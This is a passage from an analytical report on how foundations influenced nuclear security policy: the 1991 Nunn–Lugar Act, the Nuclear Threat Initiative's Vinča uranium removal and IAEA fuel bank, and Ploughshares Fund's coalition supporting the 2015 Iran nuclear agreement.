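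Les Aspin, who chaired the equivalent committee in the House of Representatives, had meanwhile proposed $1 billion in humanitarian aid. The two men combined their ideas in an addition to the annual defence bill. It offered the Soviets humanitarian aid, help with transporting, storing and dismantling weapons, money to convert arms factories, environmental clean-up, and housing and training for discharged missile officers.

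On 13 November, Nunn and Aspin withdrew the proposal. The White House had given them little support, and many in Congress saw the plan as foreign aid at a time when voters wanted money spent at home.

In late October Viktor Mikhailov, the Soviet deputy minister of atomic energy, told a group of senators in Washington that his country lacked the facilities and money to store and dismantle its weapons, and asked them for help. Gorbachev's adviser Aleksandr Yakovlev and two Soviet defence analysts, Sergey Rogov and Andrey Kokoshin, had given similar warnings in Washington by mid-November.

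On 19 November, Hamburg brought Carter, Perry and Steinbruner to meet Nunn and Lugar. Participants disagree about whose office they used. Carter summarised the Harvard study, and he and Perry later wrote that the senators and their staff were already working on a similar plan. After the meeting, Carter stayed behind with three Senate aides, Robert Bell, Ken Myers and Richard Combs, to draft a bill.

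On 21 November, Nunn and Lugar hosted a breakfast for 16 senators from both parties, where Carter repeated his briefing. The group agreed on $500 million for destroying weapons and $200 million for humanitarian aid. Carter and Perry say some of the senators had motives besides the danger, and that Nunn swore Carter to secrecy about the bargaining.

On 22 November, Nunn and Lugar published an article in the *Washington Post* urging Congress to act. The Senate passed the annual defence bill the same day, without the Nunn–Aspin proposal.

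On 25 November, the senators offered their plan as an amendment to an uncontroversial bill on transferring tanks to NATO allies. Nunn argued that the money was self-defence rather than foreign aid, and that it would come out of the existing defence budget. He still had no clear support from the White House, only an understanding that it did not object.

Malcolm Wallop of Wyoming raised the main objections. The Soviets had already committed to destroying many of the weapons, so American money might just free Soviet money for other uses. The amendment required the Soviets to make a "substantial" investment of their own, and Wallop asked who would decide what counted as substantial. Lugar answered that the president would. The amendment passed 86 to 8.

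Carter and Perry's 1999 book dates the vote to 28 November, but the U.S. Senate's official list gives 25 November. Soskis writes that several senators who had voted against Nunn–Aspin changed their votes, but the list shows that the Senate held no recorded vote on that proposal. Senators did change their minds, and Nunn and Lugar called it the most abrupt shift in Senate opinion they had ever seen, but without a recorded vote there is no way to count how many did.

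Sources also give different sums, partly because Congress reduced them. The Los Angeles Times, in *Senate Votes $700 Million for Soviet Aid*, reported that the Senate had approved $500 million for weapons and, in a separate vote of 87 to 7, $200 million for an airlift of food and medicine. Congress agreed on the final text of the *Soviet Nuclear Threat Reduction Act of 1991* on 27 November, and President George H. W. Bush signed it on 12 December. The final version, part of the *Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty Implementation Act of 1991*, limited spending to $400 million for weapons and $100 million for the airlift. "$500 million" can therefore mean either the Senate's figure for weapons or the total in the law.

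### What the programme dismantled

The law allowed the Pentagon to move money but did not require it to spend any. Before a country could receive help with its weapons, the president had to certify that it was committed to six conditions, including obeying arms control agreements, letting Americans verify that weapons were destroyed and respecting human rights.

Spending began slowly. *Russian Nuclear Weapons* (1992), a July report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, found that there was no shortage of money but that officials had not yet assigned most of the $400 million to specific projects. American and Russian officials had negotiated several agreements but were still working out how to handle the arsenal.

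Carnegie helped keep the programme going. In March 1992 it subsidised a trip to Russia and Ukraine by Nunn, Lugar and two other senators, accompanied by Hamburg, Carter and Perry. The senators then persuaded Congress to add some of what Nunn and Aspin had originally wanted, including clean-up and housing for discharged officers. Congress also raised the limit to $800 million over two years. Under President Clinton, Perry became secretary of defense and Carter ran the programme as an assistant secretary.

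Soskis cites Lugar's figures for what the programme had dismantled or eliminated by December 2009:

| Item | Number |
|---|---|
| Nuclear warheads | 7,514 |
| Intercontinental ballistic missiles | 768 |
| Sites for those missiles | 498 |
| Submarine-launched ballistic missiles | 651 |
| Bombers | 155 |
| Nuclear submarines | 32 |
| Chemical weapons | 960 metric tons |

By the programme's twenty-fifth anniversary, the totals had risen to 2,650 missiles and bombers and more than 11,000 warheads, at a cost of over $15 billion, according to Gloria Duffy, president of the Commonwealth Club, a public affairs forum in California. Her warhead figure includes warheads that the programme only helped to eliminate. Within four years of the law, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had all agreed to give up nuclear weapons. In 1994 the programme also removed about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from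 Kazakhstan, which Carnegie Corporation of New York says was enough for 20 to 30 weapons.

These totals overstate the difference the programme made, because the Soviets had already promised to destroy many of the weapons. If the 40-year estimate was right, American money mainly sped up their destruction by decades. It also gave American officials a reason to be at the sites and a way to verify the work while the new governments were still deciding what to do with the weapons they had inherited.

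### Whether philanthropy caused the law

In a summary of its nuclear work, Carnegie says that *Soviet Nuclear Fission* "led to the development" of the Nunn–Lugar Act. Duffy similarly credits scholars funded by private philanthropy with conceiving the act's approach in 1990 and 1991.

The order of events in November seems to support them. Nunn's plan failed on 13 November, Carter briefed the senators on 19 and 21 November, and a similar plan passed on 25 November with 86 votes. But several other changes in those 12 days could also have won votes. Nunn found a Republican partner in Lugar. The sponsors dropped the factory conversion and the retraining of soldiers, moved humanitarian aid into a separate amendment and added conditions. According to the Los Angeles Times, the two parties also agreed to stop using aid to the Soviet Union against each other.

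The wording of the law is better evidence of the Harvard study's influence. On 25 November Nunn told the Senate that the study had identified three dangers: the weapons might end up divided among the new states in an unsafe or unstable way; someone might seize, steal, sell or use them; and weapons or expertise might leak abroad. The same three dangers appear, in almost the same words, in the amendment's findings and in the final law. Soskis left open how far the study shaped the text. The Congressional Record settles part of that question by showing that the study supplied the law's statement of the problem.

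The remedy is harder to credit to the study, because Nunn and Aspin had proposed paying for the transport, storage and dismantling of nuclear and chemical weapons before Carter gave his briefing. Other provisions came from senators, including the condition on verification, which Jesse Helms of North Carolina suggested. Nunn may have picked up some of his ideas earlier from the same scholars, since he had been meeting them at Carnegie's events for years, but none of the accounts Soskis collected shows which ideas.

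Soviet officials also have a strong claim to credit for the act. Ted Stevens, an Alaska Republican, told the Senate that Mikhailov's group had made a "very, very compelling case", and he explained his support by citing their visit rather than Carter's briefing. Lugar also gave weight to the Russian warnings in a 1999 article. One American expert told the political scientist Sara Kutchesfahani that none of it would have happened without Russian involvement.

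Kutchesfahani, whose 2010 doctoral thesis Soskis quotes at length, argues that an "epistemic community" persuaded Congress. The term means a network of experts who share an understanding of a problem and whose knowledge policymakers respect. She counts both the American scholars and the Soviet visitors as members. In her account, the experts defined the problem as a threat to security, spread the idea through regular meetings, and then reached the senators through Hamburg. One interviewee called him the "principal instigator" of the meeting, and another said his personal relationships were very important in connecting the experts to Nunn and Lugar. She also thinks the Soviets helped turn the debate from humanitarian aid to American security. Soskis doubts this, because American researchers were already making the security argument.

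One of her interviewees had worked at the Harvard centre and later served on the National Security Council staff. He said that Carter did not go to the meeting to pitch a particular programme, and that Nunn's interest had made the Harvard team work faster and with more focus. So Nunn and the Harvard team influenced each other. The interviewee thought that Congress might have lacked the substance for a law without the study, that the study would never have become law without Nunn and Lugar, and that the Harvard team and the senators might not have connected without the earlier relationships.

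Soskis thinks Nunn might have passed a similar bill without the study, but almost certainly not as quickly, and that speed may have made the difference between secure and unsecured weapons. Congress was about to go home for the year, and Nunn told the Senate he didn't know whether the same things would still be possible in February or March. On this view, the briefings brought the bill forward by perhaps two or three months.

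How much difference those months made is uncertain. Officials had still not assigned most of the money by July 1992, so passing the law in February might have delayed dismantling very little. Congress might also have found the danger easier to believe in once the Soviet Union had ceased to exist, as it had by the end of December. On the other hand, the law gave American negotiators something to offer the new governments from their first weeks, and the argument about foreign aid might have returned in an election year and defeated a later bill. Soskis's view that the study brought the law forward is well supported, but his suggestion that this kept weapons secure is much more speculative.

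These doubts also affect the estimate of leverage, which credits $10 million of philanthropy with 10 per cent of $5 billion in public spending. The $10 million is a judgement, as is the 10 per cent. Ford's 1973 appropriation, Carnegie's programme up to 1990 and MacArthur's grants under Adams total about $187 million. If all of that counts as the cost of having the right experts ready, the return falls from 50 to 1 to less than 3 to 1. This understates the return, because the same money also paid for a great deal of other work. But the $10 million figure is too low if it leaves out the years of training and meetings that made the briefings possible.

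Soskis could not establish whether Carter's team would have done the research without foundation money, since Harvard might have supported some of it. He also could not say how much credit belongs to MacArthur or W. Alton Jones rather than Carnegie, whose part is better documented. He found the least information about the long-term grants that built the field, although these may have mattered most. Nearly all the accounts come from participants, who had little reason to play down the meetings Carnegie arranged, and many of them had worked together for years.

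The evidence supports only the claim that foundations paid for a group of experts who had worked out the problem in detail and already knew the senators when an opportunity to change policy arose. Nunn and the Soviet visitors did much to create that opportunity. A casebook on foundations edited by Joel Fleishman, which Soskis also cites, calls a direct link from the grants to the law "a gross oversimplification".

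### How long the funding lasted

Ford had foreseen that universities might lose interest in the subject. In 1978 it gave Cornell a $500,000 endowment, and Cornell agreed to add $250,000. The university also promised the programme at least $30,000 a year on top of the endowment's income, rising as its budget grew. Evangelista reports that Cornell never paid the annual sum. A vice president warned in 1983 that the university might be "delinquent" on a related promise to raise more endowment, and later attempts to make administrators keep the commitments failed. Ford does not seem to have enforced the agreement. Harvard gave its centre permanent office space, and the Belfer family endowed it again in 1997.

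The foundations changed their priorities soon after the law passed. In the early 1990s Ford turned towards social justice and education within the United States. MacArthur kept funding research on international security until 2005, but widened its grants to cover subjects such as migration and sustainability. It later funded work on nuclear weapons again for several years before leaving that field.

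New funders appeared after the attacks of 11 September 2001. From 2008 the Pentagon's Minerva programme typically spent $15 million to $20 million a year on university social science. Foundations set up by the libertarian industrialists Charles and David Koch, who opposed American military interventions abroad, gave university security centres about $25 million between 2015 and 2019. Evangelista doubts that the government is more dependable than private donors, and the Trump administration shut Minerva down in 2025.

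## The Nuclear Threat Initiative: removing uranium from Vinča and creating a fuel bank

The Nunn–Lugar programme dealt with the former Soviet Union. In January 2001 Sam Nunn, who had by then left the Senate, set up the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) with Ted Turner, the founder of CNN. They created the charity to work on nuclear dangers that governments were neglecting. NTI pays for research and public education, including on biological threats, but it also takes part in operations.

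According to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Nuclear Threat Initiative* (2011), the charity began after Turner saw a television report that Russia and the United States still kept many nuclear weapons ready for prompt launch. He wanted to pursue abolition directly, while Nunn preferred practical steps. A study persuaded them that a private organisation could make a difference if it combined influential voices with direct action.

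Turner pledged $250 million in shares of the internet company AOL. The founders expected NTI to give the money away over five years and then close. It committed about $35 million in its first year, but then AOL's share price collapsed and NTI nearly had to shut down. Other donors kept it going, including Carnegie, which gave it nearly $4 million between 2004 and 2011.

### The uranium at Vinča

The Vinča Institute of Nuclear Sciences, just outside Belgrade, stopped using its Soviet-built research reactor in 1984 but kept 48 kilograms of unused uranium fuel. Natural uranium is about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the form that can sustain the chain reaction in a bomb. The Vinča fuel had been enriched to 80 per cent, high enough for a weapon. Unused fuel is also barely radioactive, so a thief could carry it without heavy shielding and detectors might miss it.

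In *Project Vinca*, Bleek (2003) used interviews with American, international and NTI officials to reconstruct what followed. He judged that 48 kilograms of uranium was barely enough for one bomb of the simple design that terrorists would probably try. The US government's public figure of two and a half bombs assumed a more sophisticated design.

Stealing the fuel would also have been hard. It consisted of 5,046 small slugs, mostly aluminium, weighing about 800 kilograms in total. A thief would have had to take thousands of them and separate out the uranium, which a representative of a French nuclear company called "work for monks in a monastery". However, the method for separating it has been published, and the institute had few armed guards. In the 1990s its director let underpaid staff clock in and then leave for second jobs. One State Department official told Bleek that people exaggerated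 the danger "for political purposes", though the official agreed with those purposes.

American officials had known about the uranium since about 1995. They did not want to give Slobodan Milošević, Yugoslavia's leader, a bargaining chip, and Russia said it had no legal basis for taking back the fuel it had supplied. Milošević lost power in October 2000. The following spring Debra Cagan, a State Department official, began planning to remove the fuel.

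### What NTI's $5 million bought

Serbia's science minister, Dragan Domazet, would not give up the fresh fuel without help in dealing with Vinča's spent fuel. The site had about 2.4 tons of it, most of it low-enriched, in an ageing storage pool. The spent fuel was less useful to a bomb-maker than the fresh fuel, but it was a serious environmental hazard.

Laura Holgate, a vice president of NTI, told RFE/RL (2002) that Congress typically barred officials from spending non-proliferation money on anything that looked environmental. In July 2001 Cagan therefore asked NTI for $5 million and wanted an answer within a week. Turner first asked why the government couldn't pay. NTI took five days to approve the grant, which was its largest at the time.

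The plan stalled after the attacks of 11 September, and Nunn twice called the deputy secretary of state, Richard Armitage, to keep it from being dropped. American negotiators went to Belgrade in February 2002 with orders not to discuss NTI's money. They offered $700,000 for the fresh fuel and left after two days without an agreement. Holgate arrived a few days later, promised NTI's support, and reached an agreement in principle with Domazet.

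The State Department did not want a private organisation in a deal on bomb material, so the parties negotiated two parallel sets of agreements, one on removing the fresh fuel and the other on NTI's help with the spent fuel. NTI lacked the expertise to manage the clean-up, so it paid for it through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog. The IAEA added about $2 million of its own.

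On 22 August 2002, the fuel travelled to Belgrade airport under the protection of 1,200 armed guards, while two decoy convoys took other routes. A Russian aircraft then flew the fuel to Russia for dilution. Bleek lists American payments totalling about $2.5 million for buying, moving and processing the fuel, which is half of what NTI had pledged.

When it announced the grant, NTI (2002) said that the US government had no authority to help with spent fuel, and Nunn said he believed the project would not have gone forward without NTI. Officials later cast doubt on the claim about authority. The State Department's Nonproliferation and Disarmament Fund, which paid for much of the operation, could act despite "any other provision of law". But its officials thought an environmental clean-up was a poor use of a small budget, and they did not want the United States to seem responsible for spent fuel.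 One official told Bleek that the government could "absolutely" have done the work itself, but probably not in the time available.

NTI therefore made up for the government's reluctance and slowness at least as much as for a gap in the law. That autumn Holgate was astonished when senior officials assured congressional staff that they had all the authority and money they needed. Bleek thought such assurances made it harder for NTI to persuade Congress to give officials clearer powers.

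### How governments took over the work

Officials did not ask NTI to help with the next planned removal, from Uzbekistan. In September 2003 the United States paid to send 14 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from Romania to Russia. Spent fuel took longer to return. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2004) attributed the delays partly to Russia's plan for a separate environmental assessment of each shipment. By January 2009, returning both fresh and spent fuel to Russia was part of the regular work of the US National Nuclear Security Administration, according to its *Nuclear & Radiological Material Removal*.

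The rest of Vinča's fuel did not leave for another eight years. An IAEA official had told Bleek that $5 million could not solve the spent fuel problem, and a year after the airlift the agency had spent only about $500,000 of the money it and NTI had committed. In 2008 the European Commission signed an agreement worth $8.63 million, but the project still needed another $25 million, according to Scoop's *UN-backed effort to remove dangerous nuclear fuel from Serbia moves ahead* (2008). The last spent fuel left in 2010. *Statement by Sam Nunn on Removal of All Highly Enriched Uranium* noted that it contained 13 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

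If NTI had refused in 2001, the fresh fuel would probably have left Vinča anyway once the government programme began to handle spent fuel. If so, NTI's grant brought the removal forward by several years. The benefit depends on how likely theft was in those years, and Bleek's interviewees disagreed about that.

### Why an assured fuel supply might prevent enrichment

The fuel bank was a much larger project, aimed at countries that had no bomb material but might one day build plants able to make it. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to less than 5 per cent uranium-235, and a plant that can produce that fuel can also produce material for weapons.

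Enriching uranium to reactor grade takes most of the work needed to reach weapons grade. About 7 of every 1,000 atoms in natural uranium are uranium-235. Leaving aside losses, a plant has to remove about 825 of the other atoms to reach 4 per cent, a reactor grade, and only about 167 more to reach 90 per cent, a typical level for weapons. A later government could therefore use an enrichment plant built for electricity to make uranium for bombs.

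Countries can buy reactor fuel on the world market instead of enriching uranium themselves, but they may worry that suppliers will cut them off in a political dispute. A fuel reserve under international control should ease that worry. It should also make it harder for a government that secretly wants weapons to claim that it needs its own enrichment plant for energy security. Experts had discussed the idea for decades, and the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, was promoting a version of it by 2003.

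### Buffett's matching condition

The investor Warren Buffett advised NTI and had told Nunn to bring him "a big idea". In September 2006 Nunn announced in Vienna that NTI would give the IAEA $50 million of Buffett's money towards a reserve of low-enriched uranium. Within two years, governments had to contribute another $100 million and the IAEA had to approve the reserve. According to NTI's own history of the project, *The IAEA LEU Bank* (2017), Nunn had first suggested that governments match the gift one to one. Buffett insisted on two to one because he wanted countries to do more than express support.

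| Donor | Date of pledge | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| NTI, with Buffett's money | September 2006 | $50 million |
| United States | December 2007 | $50 million |
| Norway | February 2008 | $5 million |
| United Arab Emirates | August 2008 | $10 million |
| European Union | December 2008 | About $32 million |
| Kuwait | March 2009 | $10 million |

The American pledge alone would have been enough for a one-to-one match. Because Buffett required two to one, NTI had to find other donors. Two of them were Gulf states, which helped answer the suspicion that the bank was a Western scheme to keep nuclear technology from everyone else. Buffett would give nothing unless the full match was raised. The first four governments had pledged about $97 million, so Kuwait could meet his financial condition with only $10 million.

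Buffett agreed to extend the deadline three times, by a year each time, because NTI could show him that the project was progressing. NTI's staff still thought the deadline was useful because, without one, governments would have felt no pressure to act and the early donors' money could have been tied up indefinitely.

Governments pledged about $107 million, or roughly two dollars for every philanthropic dollar. This ratio is based on recorded pledges, whereas the Nunn–Lugar estimate relies on a guess about how much credit the funders deserve. Still, some of the governments might have paid for a reserve anyway, and Russia was already offering to set one up at its own expense.

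### Objections from states that feared losing rights

The money was in place by March 2009, but the IAEA's board took until December 2010 to approve the bank. Some early proposals for fuel banks would have required countries to give up enrichment in return for access. The NTI plan did not, but many developing countries suspected that it would lead to such a requirement. They regarded enrichment as a right under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1970 agreement in which most states promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and kept access to civilian nuclear technology.

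The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reported that, at a board meeting in June 2009, developing countries refused to support anything that might endanger their "inalienable and sovereign right" to make their own fuel. They also objected to describing enrichment as "sensitive". That November, a group of developing countries argued in the G77's *IAEA Matters* (2009) that the board should agree on common principles for all fuel-supply schemes before considering any of them individually. The board approved Russia's reserve the same month, by 23 votes to 8.

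NTI's plan passed on 3 December 2010 with 28 votes in favour, none against and six abstentions. The country-by-country votes in Horner's *IAEA Board Approves Fuel Bank Plan* show that none of the eight countries that opposed the Russian plan voted for NTI's. Argentina, Brazil, South Africa and Venezuela abstained, Pakistan stayed away, and Cuba, Egypt and Malaysia had left the board. American lobbying and a less hostile board probably contributed more to the result than critics changing their minds. However, India and Kenya, which had abstained on the Russian plan, voted for NTI's.

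The supporters also compromised on the wording. The approved plan states that countries' rights to build or expand their own fuel production "shall remain intact", and that a country does not have to give up enrichment to qualify for fuel. This made the bank acceptable to more governments, but meant that it could only persuade countries not to enrich. Even so, the chief delegate of Iran, which was not on the board, called it "a new problem", according to an Associated Press report carried by Fox News.

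### Nine years from approval to a full store

Kazakhstan, by then free of nuclear weapons, was the only country that offered to host the bank. Its Ulba Metallurgical Plant, in the city of Oskemen, already handled uranium. Negotiations over safety, security and other terms lasted until August 2015, and Nunn complained in the *New York Times* about the delay. Kazakhstan agreed to build the storage facility and pay its running costs, and the IAEA pays one euro a year.

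The store opened with no fuel in it at a ceremony on 29 August 2017. In 2018 the IAEA signed purchase contracts with Kazatomprom, Kazakhstan's national uranium company, and Orano, a French company. The fuel arrived in October and December 2019, 13 years after Buffett's pledge. Kazatomprom's share had gone to Russia for enrichment, according to The Astana Times' *IAEA LEU Bank completes second shipment of low enriched uranium*.

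The bank holds 90 tonnes of uranium, enough to fill the core of one large reactor or to refuel it three times. A country can buy from it only if exceptional circumstances have cut off its supply and it cannot get fuel any other way. The country must also accept IAEA inspection of all its nuclear activities and have no unresolved inspection issue before the IAEA's board. It pays to replace the uranium it takes and cannot enrich it further without the IAEA's consent.

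Even a country that qualifies would receive uranium in a chemical form that reactors can't use. As Trend pointed out, the country has no guarantee that one of the few manufacturers will make that uranium into fuel rods. NTI defends this choice in its history, arguing that reactors use many types of fuel, so a stock of finished rods would cost much more and suit fewer countries.

### Whether the bank has worked

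No country is known to have drawn on the bank. The Ulba plant said that nobody had requested fuel since the bank became operational, according to The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*, and the IAEA still says the bank holds the full 90 tonnes. The bank's designers meant it as insurance, so the lack of requests is not in itself a failure. Holgate said that "no one loses" if the fuel stays in the store.

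There is no clear case of a country deciding against enrichment because of the bank, which would be a better test of its effect. The United Arab Emirates comes closest. It has ruled out enrichment and helped pay for the bank, but its ambassador told NTI that it contributed because the project fitted its existing policy, under which it planned to buy fuel on the international market.

Robert Einhorn, a proliferation expert at the Brookings Institution, doubted in 2017 that the bank would change much. He said in BuzzFeed News' *The World’s First Uranium Bank Is Getting Ready For Withdrawals* that the market already had diverse suppliers, and that a country set on having a weapons option could still claim to need its own enrichment plant. He thought it very unlikely that the bank would have stopped Iran from enriching uranium.

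The eligibility rules strengthen his argument. The countries with most reason to fear a cut-off are those that other governments already suspect, and an unresolved inspection problem disqualifies them. The bank is therefore most useful to a country that has a clean record, is starting a small nuclear programme and hasn't decided whether to enrich uranium. The bank might reassure such a country without the country ever saying so, and the country would also have other reasons to buy fuel abroad, including the high cost of an enrichment plant. Russia and the United States also keep fuel reserves, so NTI's contribution was a reserve that no single government controls.

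The bank remains in place in 2026. Its agreement with Kazakhstan took effect in January 2017 for ten years and renews automatically for another ten in January 2027 unless either side ends it. Kazakhstan may also take on the more urgent task of receiving Iran's stockpile of uranium enriched close to weapons grade. In May 2026 the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, said the country was willing to do so if Washington and Tehran reached a deal, according to Dawn's *Kazakhstan open to taking Iran’s uranium stockpile, IAEA chief tells FT* (2026). NTI can claim little credit for that offer because, according to The Times of Central Asia, Kazakhstan had hosted talks on Iran's nuclear programme in 2013 and supplied uranium under the 2015 agreement with Iran, years before the bank received any fuel.

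## The Ploughshares Fund and the campaign for the Iran nuclear agreement

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States and five other powers to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. According to Ploughshares Fund, Iran removed two-thirds of its centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium), disabled a reactor that could have made plutonium, shipped tons of enriched uranium abroad and accepted unusually strict inspections. The agreement was not a treaty, so it did not need the Senate's consent. WBUR (2015) explained that Congress instead had until mid-September to pass a resolution of disapproval, which would have stopped President Obama from lifting many of the sanctions. Obama had promised to veto any such resolution, and Congress can override a veto only with two-thirds of both houses. He could therefore keep the agreement with the votes of 34 of the 100 senators,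 all from his own party.

Ploughshares, the public charity that funded J Street, organised a coalition to keep those votes. By then American foundations had funded work on Iran for more than a decade.

### Unofficial talks with Iran, 2002–2008

The Rockefeller Brothers Fund, a private foundation in New York, opened an unofficial "Track II" dialogue with Iranians in December 2002. The United States and Iran had had no diplomatic relations since 1980. The foundation and the United Nations Association of the USA ran the talks together, and the group met 14 times in six years, mostly in Stockholm. Slim (2010) reviewed the results for the foundation in *The U.S.-Iran Track II Dialogue (2002–2008)*, using the meeting reports and 11 interviews.

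The American team included senior former diplomats, who regularly briefed the White House, the State Department and Congress. One participant said they had persuaded key officials that Iran's government was strong and not about to collapse. The Iranians were mostly academics who were well connected to President Khatami's government, and they said their reports reached the office of the Supreme Leader. In 2005 the two teams agreed on a joint paper that proposed a diplomatic framework modelled on the 1972 Shanghai Communiqué between the United States and China.

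Mahmoud Ahmadinejad won Iran's presidency the same year, and the Iranian participants lost much of their access. In September 2007 Iran's foreign minister told the organisers that his government was suspending all such talks. Slim thought the dialogue had influenced American policy discussions more than most Track II talks do, but wrote that it is hard to trace a particular decision to an idea from a meeting.

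RBF's president, Stephen Heintz, took part in the talks himself, so the foundation knew first-hand whether they were working. But his participation also stopped RBF from funding projects that might have damaged its reputation for neutrality. Slim warned that a funder who takes part may find it hard to withdraw when a dialogue loses momentum.

Several of the Americans carried on as the Iran Project. The Philanthropy Roundtable, summarising a Bloomberg report, puts RBF's support for the project at $4.3 million and says the project's members built a relationship with Mohammad Javad Zarif, who later became Iran's chief nuclear negotiator. These contacts may have made the official talks easier, but they didn't start the talks. According to Brookings' *Deception and the Iran deal*, secret meetings between officials in 2012 achieved little, and serious negotiation began only after Iranians elected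 Hassan Rouhani in June 2013. Rouhani had campaigned on resolving the nuclear dispute.

### How Ploughshares built a coalition

Ploughshares Fund's *Annual Report 2016* (2016) describes a five-year campaign that cost $12 million. Elsewhere Ploughshares gives the total as more than $11 million over five years, and in August 2015 it told the *New York Times* that the total was $11 million over six years.

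Much of this money came from larger foundations. RBF gave Ploughshares $2.5 million for its Iran work between 2012 and 2014, according to Philanthropy New York's *With Help From Rockefeller Brothers, Ploughshares Pushes Better Ties with Iran* (2014). In November 2014 the Hewlett Foundation added $1 million in core support, and the foundation's *Ploughshares Fund* lists diplomacy with Iran among the reasons for the grant. Unlike either foundation, Ploughshares could earmark some of its money for lobbying.

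Ploughshares spent part of the money on grants and also coordinated the groups that wanted a negotiated settlement. It counted more than 85 organisations and 200 individuals in its network. These groups had already favoured diplomacy but had no regular way to share information or divide the work. *Lobbying Fight Over Iran Nuclear Deal Centers on Democrats* (Davis, 2015) reported that by that summer the coalition was meeting weekly in Ploughshares' Washington office to plan advertisements, letters and petitions.

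Each part of the coalition offered undecided Democrats something different. Dylan Williams, J Street's chief lobbyist, kept arms control experts "on speed dial" to answer lawmakers' questions about the agreement, and compared counts of likely votes with other groups. The Iran Project and others organised endorsements from former officials, whom the White House called "validators". Three dozen retired generals and admirals signed one public letter. J Street tried to reassure Democrats that they would not lose Jewish voters and donors by supporting the agreement.

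The Forward's *J Street Scored $576K Grant in White House ‘Echo Chamber’ Push* and MPR News' *Did $100K grant to NPR help sell Iran nukes deal?* list some of the grants in Ploughshares' 2015 annual report. The grants to research groups also funded nuclear work unrelated to Iran.

| Recipient | Kind of organisation | Grants in 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| J Street and its education fund | Pro-Israel lobby that favours diplomacy | $576,500 |
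| Arms Control Association | Nuclear policy research and advocacy | $282,500 |
| National Iranian American Council | Iranian American advocacy | Over $281,000 |
| Brookings Institution | Think tank | $225,000 |
| Atlantic Council | Think tank | $182,500 |
| NPR | Public radio network | $100,000 |
| Princeton University | University, for the work of a former Iranian nuclear spokesman | $70,000 |

### What each side spent

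The largest opponent was the American Israel Public Affairs Committee (AIPAC), which set up Citizens for a Nuclear Free Iran to advertise against the agreement. The NPR story *Lobbyists Spending Millions To Sway The Undecided On Iran Deal* (WYSU, 2015) reported that AIPAC and the group planned to spend $20 million to $40 million. SBS attributed the $20 million figure to the group. Eli Clifton, a journalist critical of AIPAC, later added up television ad purchases from more than 700 filings with the Federal Communications Commission.

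| Side | Amount | What it covers | Who supplied the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| For | $12 million | Ploughshares' campaign over five years | Ploughshares |
| For | $5 million | J Street's advertising in summer 2015 | Press reports of J Street's plans |
| Against | $20 million to $40 million | Planned spending by AIPAC and its new group | NPR |
| Against | Nearly $30 million | Money the new group raised | Jewish Telegraphic Agency, cited by Clifton |
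| Against | At least $14.5 million | The new group's advertisements on broadcast television, July to September 2015 | Clifton, from regulatory filings |

Clifton's own total is the most reliable of these because it comes from public records of actual purchases. It leaves out cable television, so the true sum was higher.

Ploughshares says its opponents "vastly outspent" the supporters. This is true of advertising in the summer of 2015, when opponents' documented broadcast purchases alone came to almost three times J Street's whole advertising budget. AIPAC also reported 400 meetings in congressional offices in a single week, while J Street had held about 125 with lawmakers since mid-July. The claim is harder to check for the full five years, because none of these figures covers what opponents spent before 2015. The figures also leave out the value of the president's own lobbying.

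### The "echo chamber" dispute

In May 2016 the *New York Times Magazine* published a profile of Ben Rhodes, one of Obama's deputy national security advisers. "We created an echo chamber," Rhodes told the writer, David Samuels, when asked about the many experts who had praised the agreement. "They were saying things that validated what we had given them to say." Rhodes also named Ploughshares as one of the outside groups the White House had used. Republicans took the remarks as proof that the administration had misled the public, and a House committee called Rhodes to a hearing, but he refused to attend.

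In *Ploughshares and the Iran Deal Echo Chamber*, Smith accused Ploughshares of paying researchers, journalists and lobbyists to deceive the public on the government's behalf. His best evidence came from the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group led by the physicist David Albright that did not oppose a negotiated agreement. Its staff had once belonged to a Ploughshares-sponsored email list on Iran, but left because they thought attempts to agree on a shared position too often produced poor analysis.

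In 2014 the institute complained that two advocacy groups and a news site had all left out the same fact. They had reported that Iran would turn more of its uranium enriched to nearly 20 per cent into reactor fuel, but hadn't mentioned how much of the earlier material had never ended up in fuel. The institute suspected groupthink, though it admitted that it didn't know whether the email list was responsible or still existed.

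In its reply, Ploughshares Fund said it had led the strategy group on Iran but had funded only about one-eighth of the members over five years. It had also funded organisations with a range of views, including Albright's institute. In *Setting the Record Straight*, the fund added that it had promoted negotiations long before Obama took office and that it opposed his $1 trillion plan for new nuclear weapons.

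At least one important idea passed from the experts to the White House, although Rhodes's account implies that ideas moved in the opposite direction. The Brookings article rebutting the profile says that Rhodes's most effective argument was that war was the only alternative to an agreement, and that advocates of diplomacy were using this argument before he took it up. Brookings had received money from Ploughshares, but the article's writer disagreed with the argument, which doesn't suggest that Brookings was paid to repeat it.

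The coalition seems to have consisted mainly of people who already agreed with each other, and there is little sign that the grants changed anyone's mind. This is a better answer to Smith's accusation than to the institute's complaint, because honest people who share a goal, a funder and an email list can still overlook the same inconvenient fact.

### Grants to journalists

On 20 May 2016 the Associated Press reported, in a story carried by the Press Herald, that Ploughshares had given NPR $100,000 in 2015 to help it cover the agreement and related issues. Ploughshares had given the network at least $700,000 since 2005, and every grant description since 2010 mentioned Iran. Ploughshares had also funded reporters at *The Nation* and *Mother Jones*, and a national security desk at the Center for Public Integrity, an investigative newsroom. The centre said the $70,000 it received from Ploughshares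 had not paid for coverage of the agreement.

Ploughshares said its grants did not influence what NPR reported, "nor would we want it to". Smith called this ridiculous and pointed to a strategy report Ploughshares had commissioned, which noted that earlier media grants had not produced enough coverage. But that finding was about the amount of coverage, and a grant can lead a newsroom to run more stories on a subject without changing their content. For an advocacy group, the extra attention may be valuable enough.

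NPR pays its ombudsman, Elizabeth Jensen, but her office is independent of the newsroom. In a review republished by KGOU, she examined 254 stories about the agreement broadcast since January 2015 and classed 118 as neutral. The other 136 quoted 160 people in favour and 102 against. Jensen found no evidence that NPR had taken money in return for favourable reporting, and noted that it had interviewed Obama and Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, twice each.

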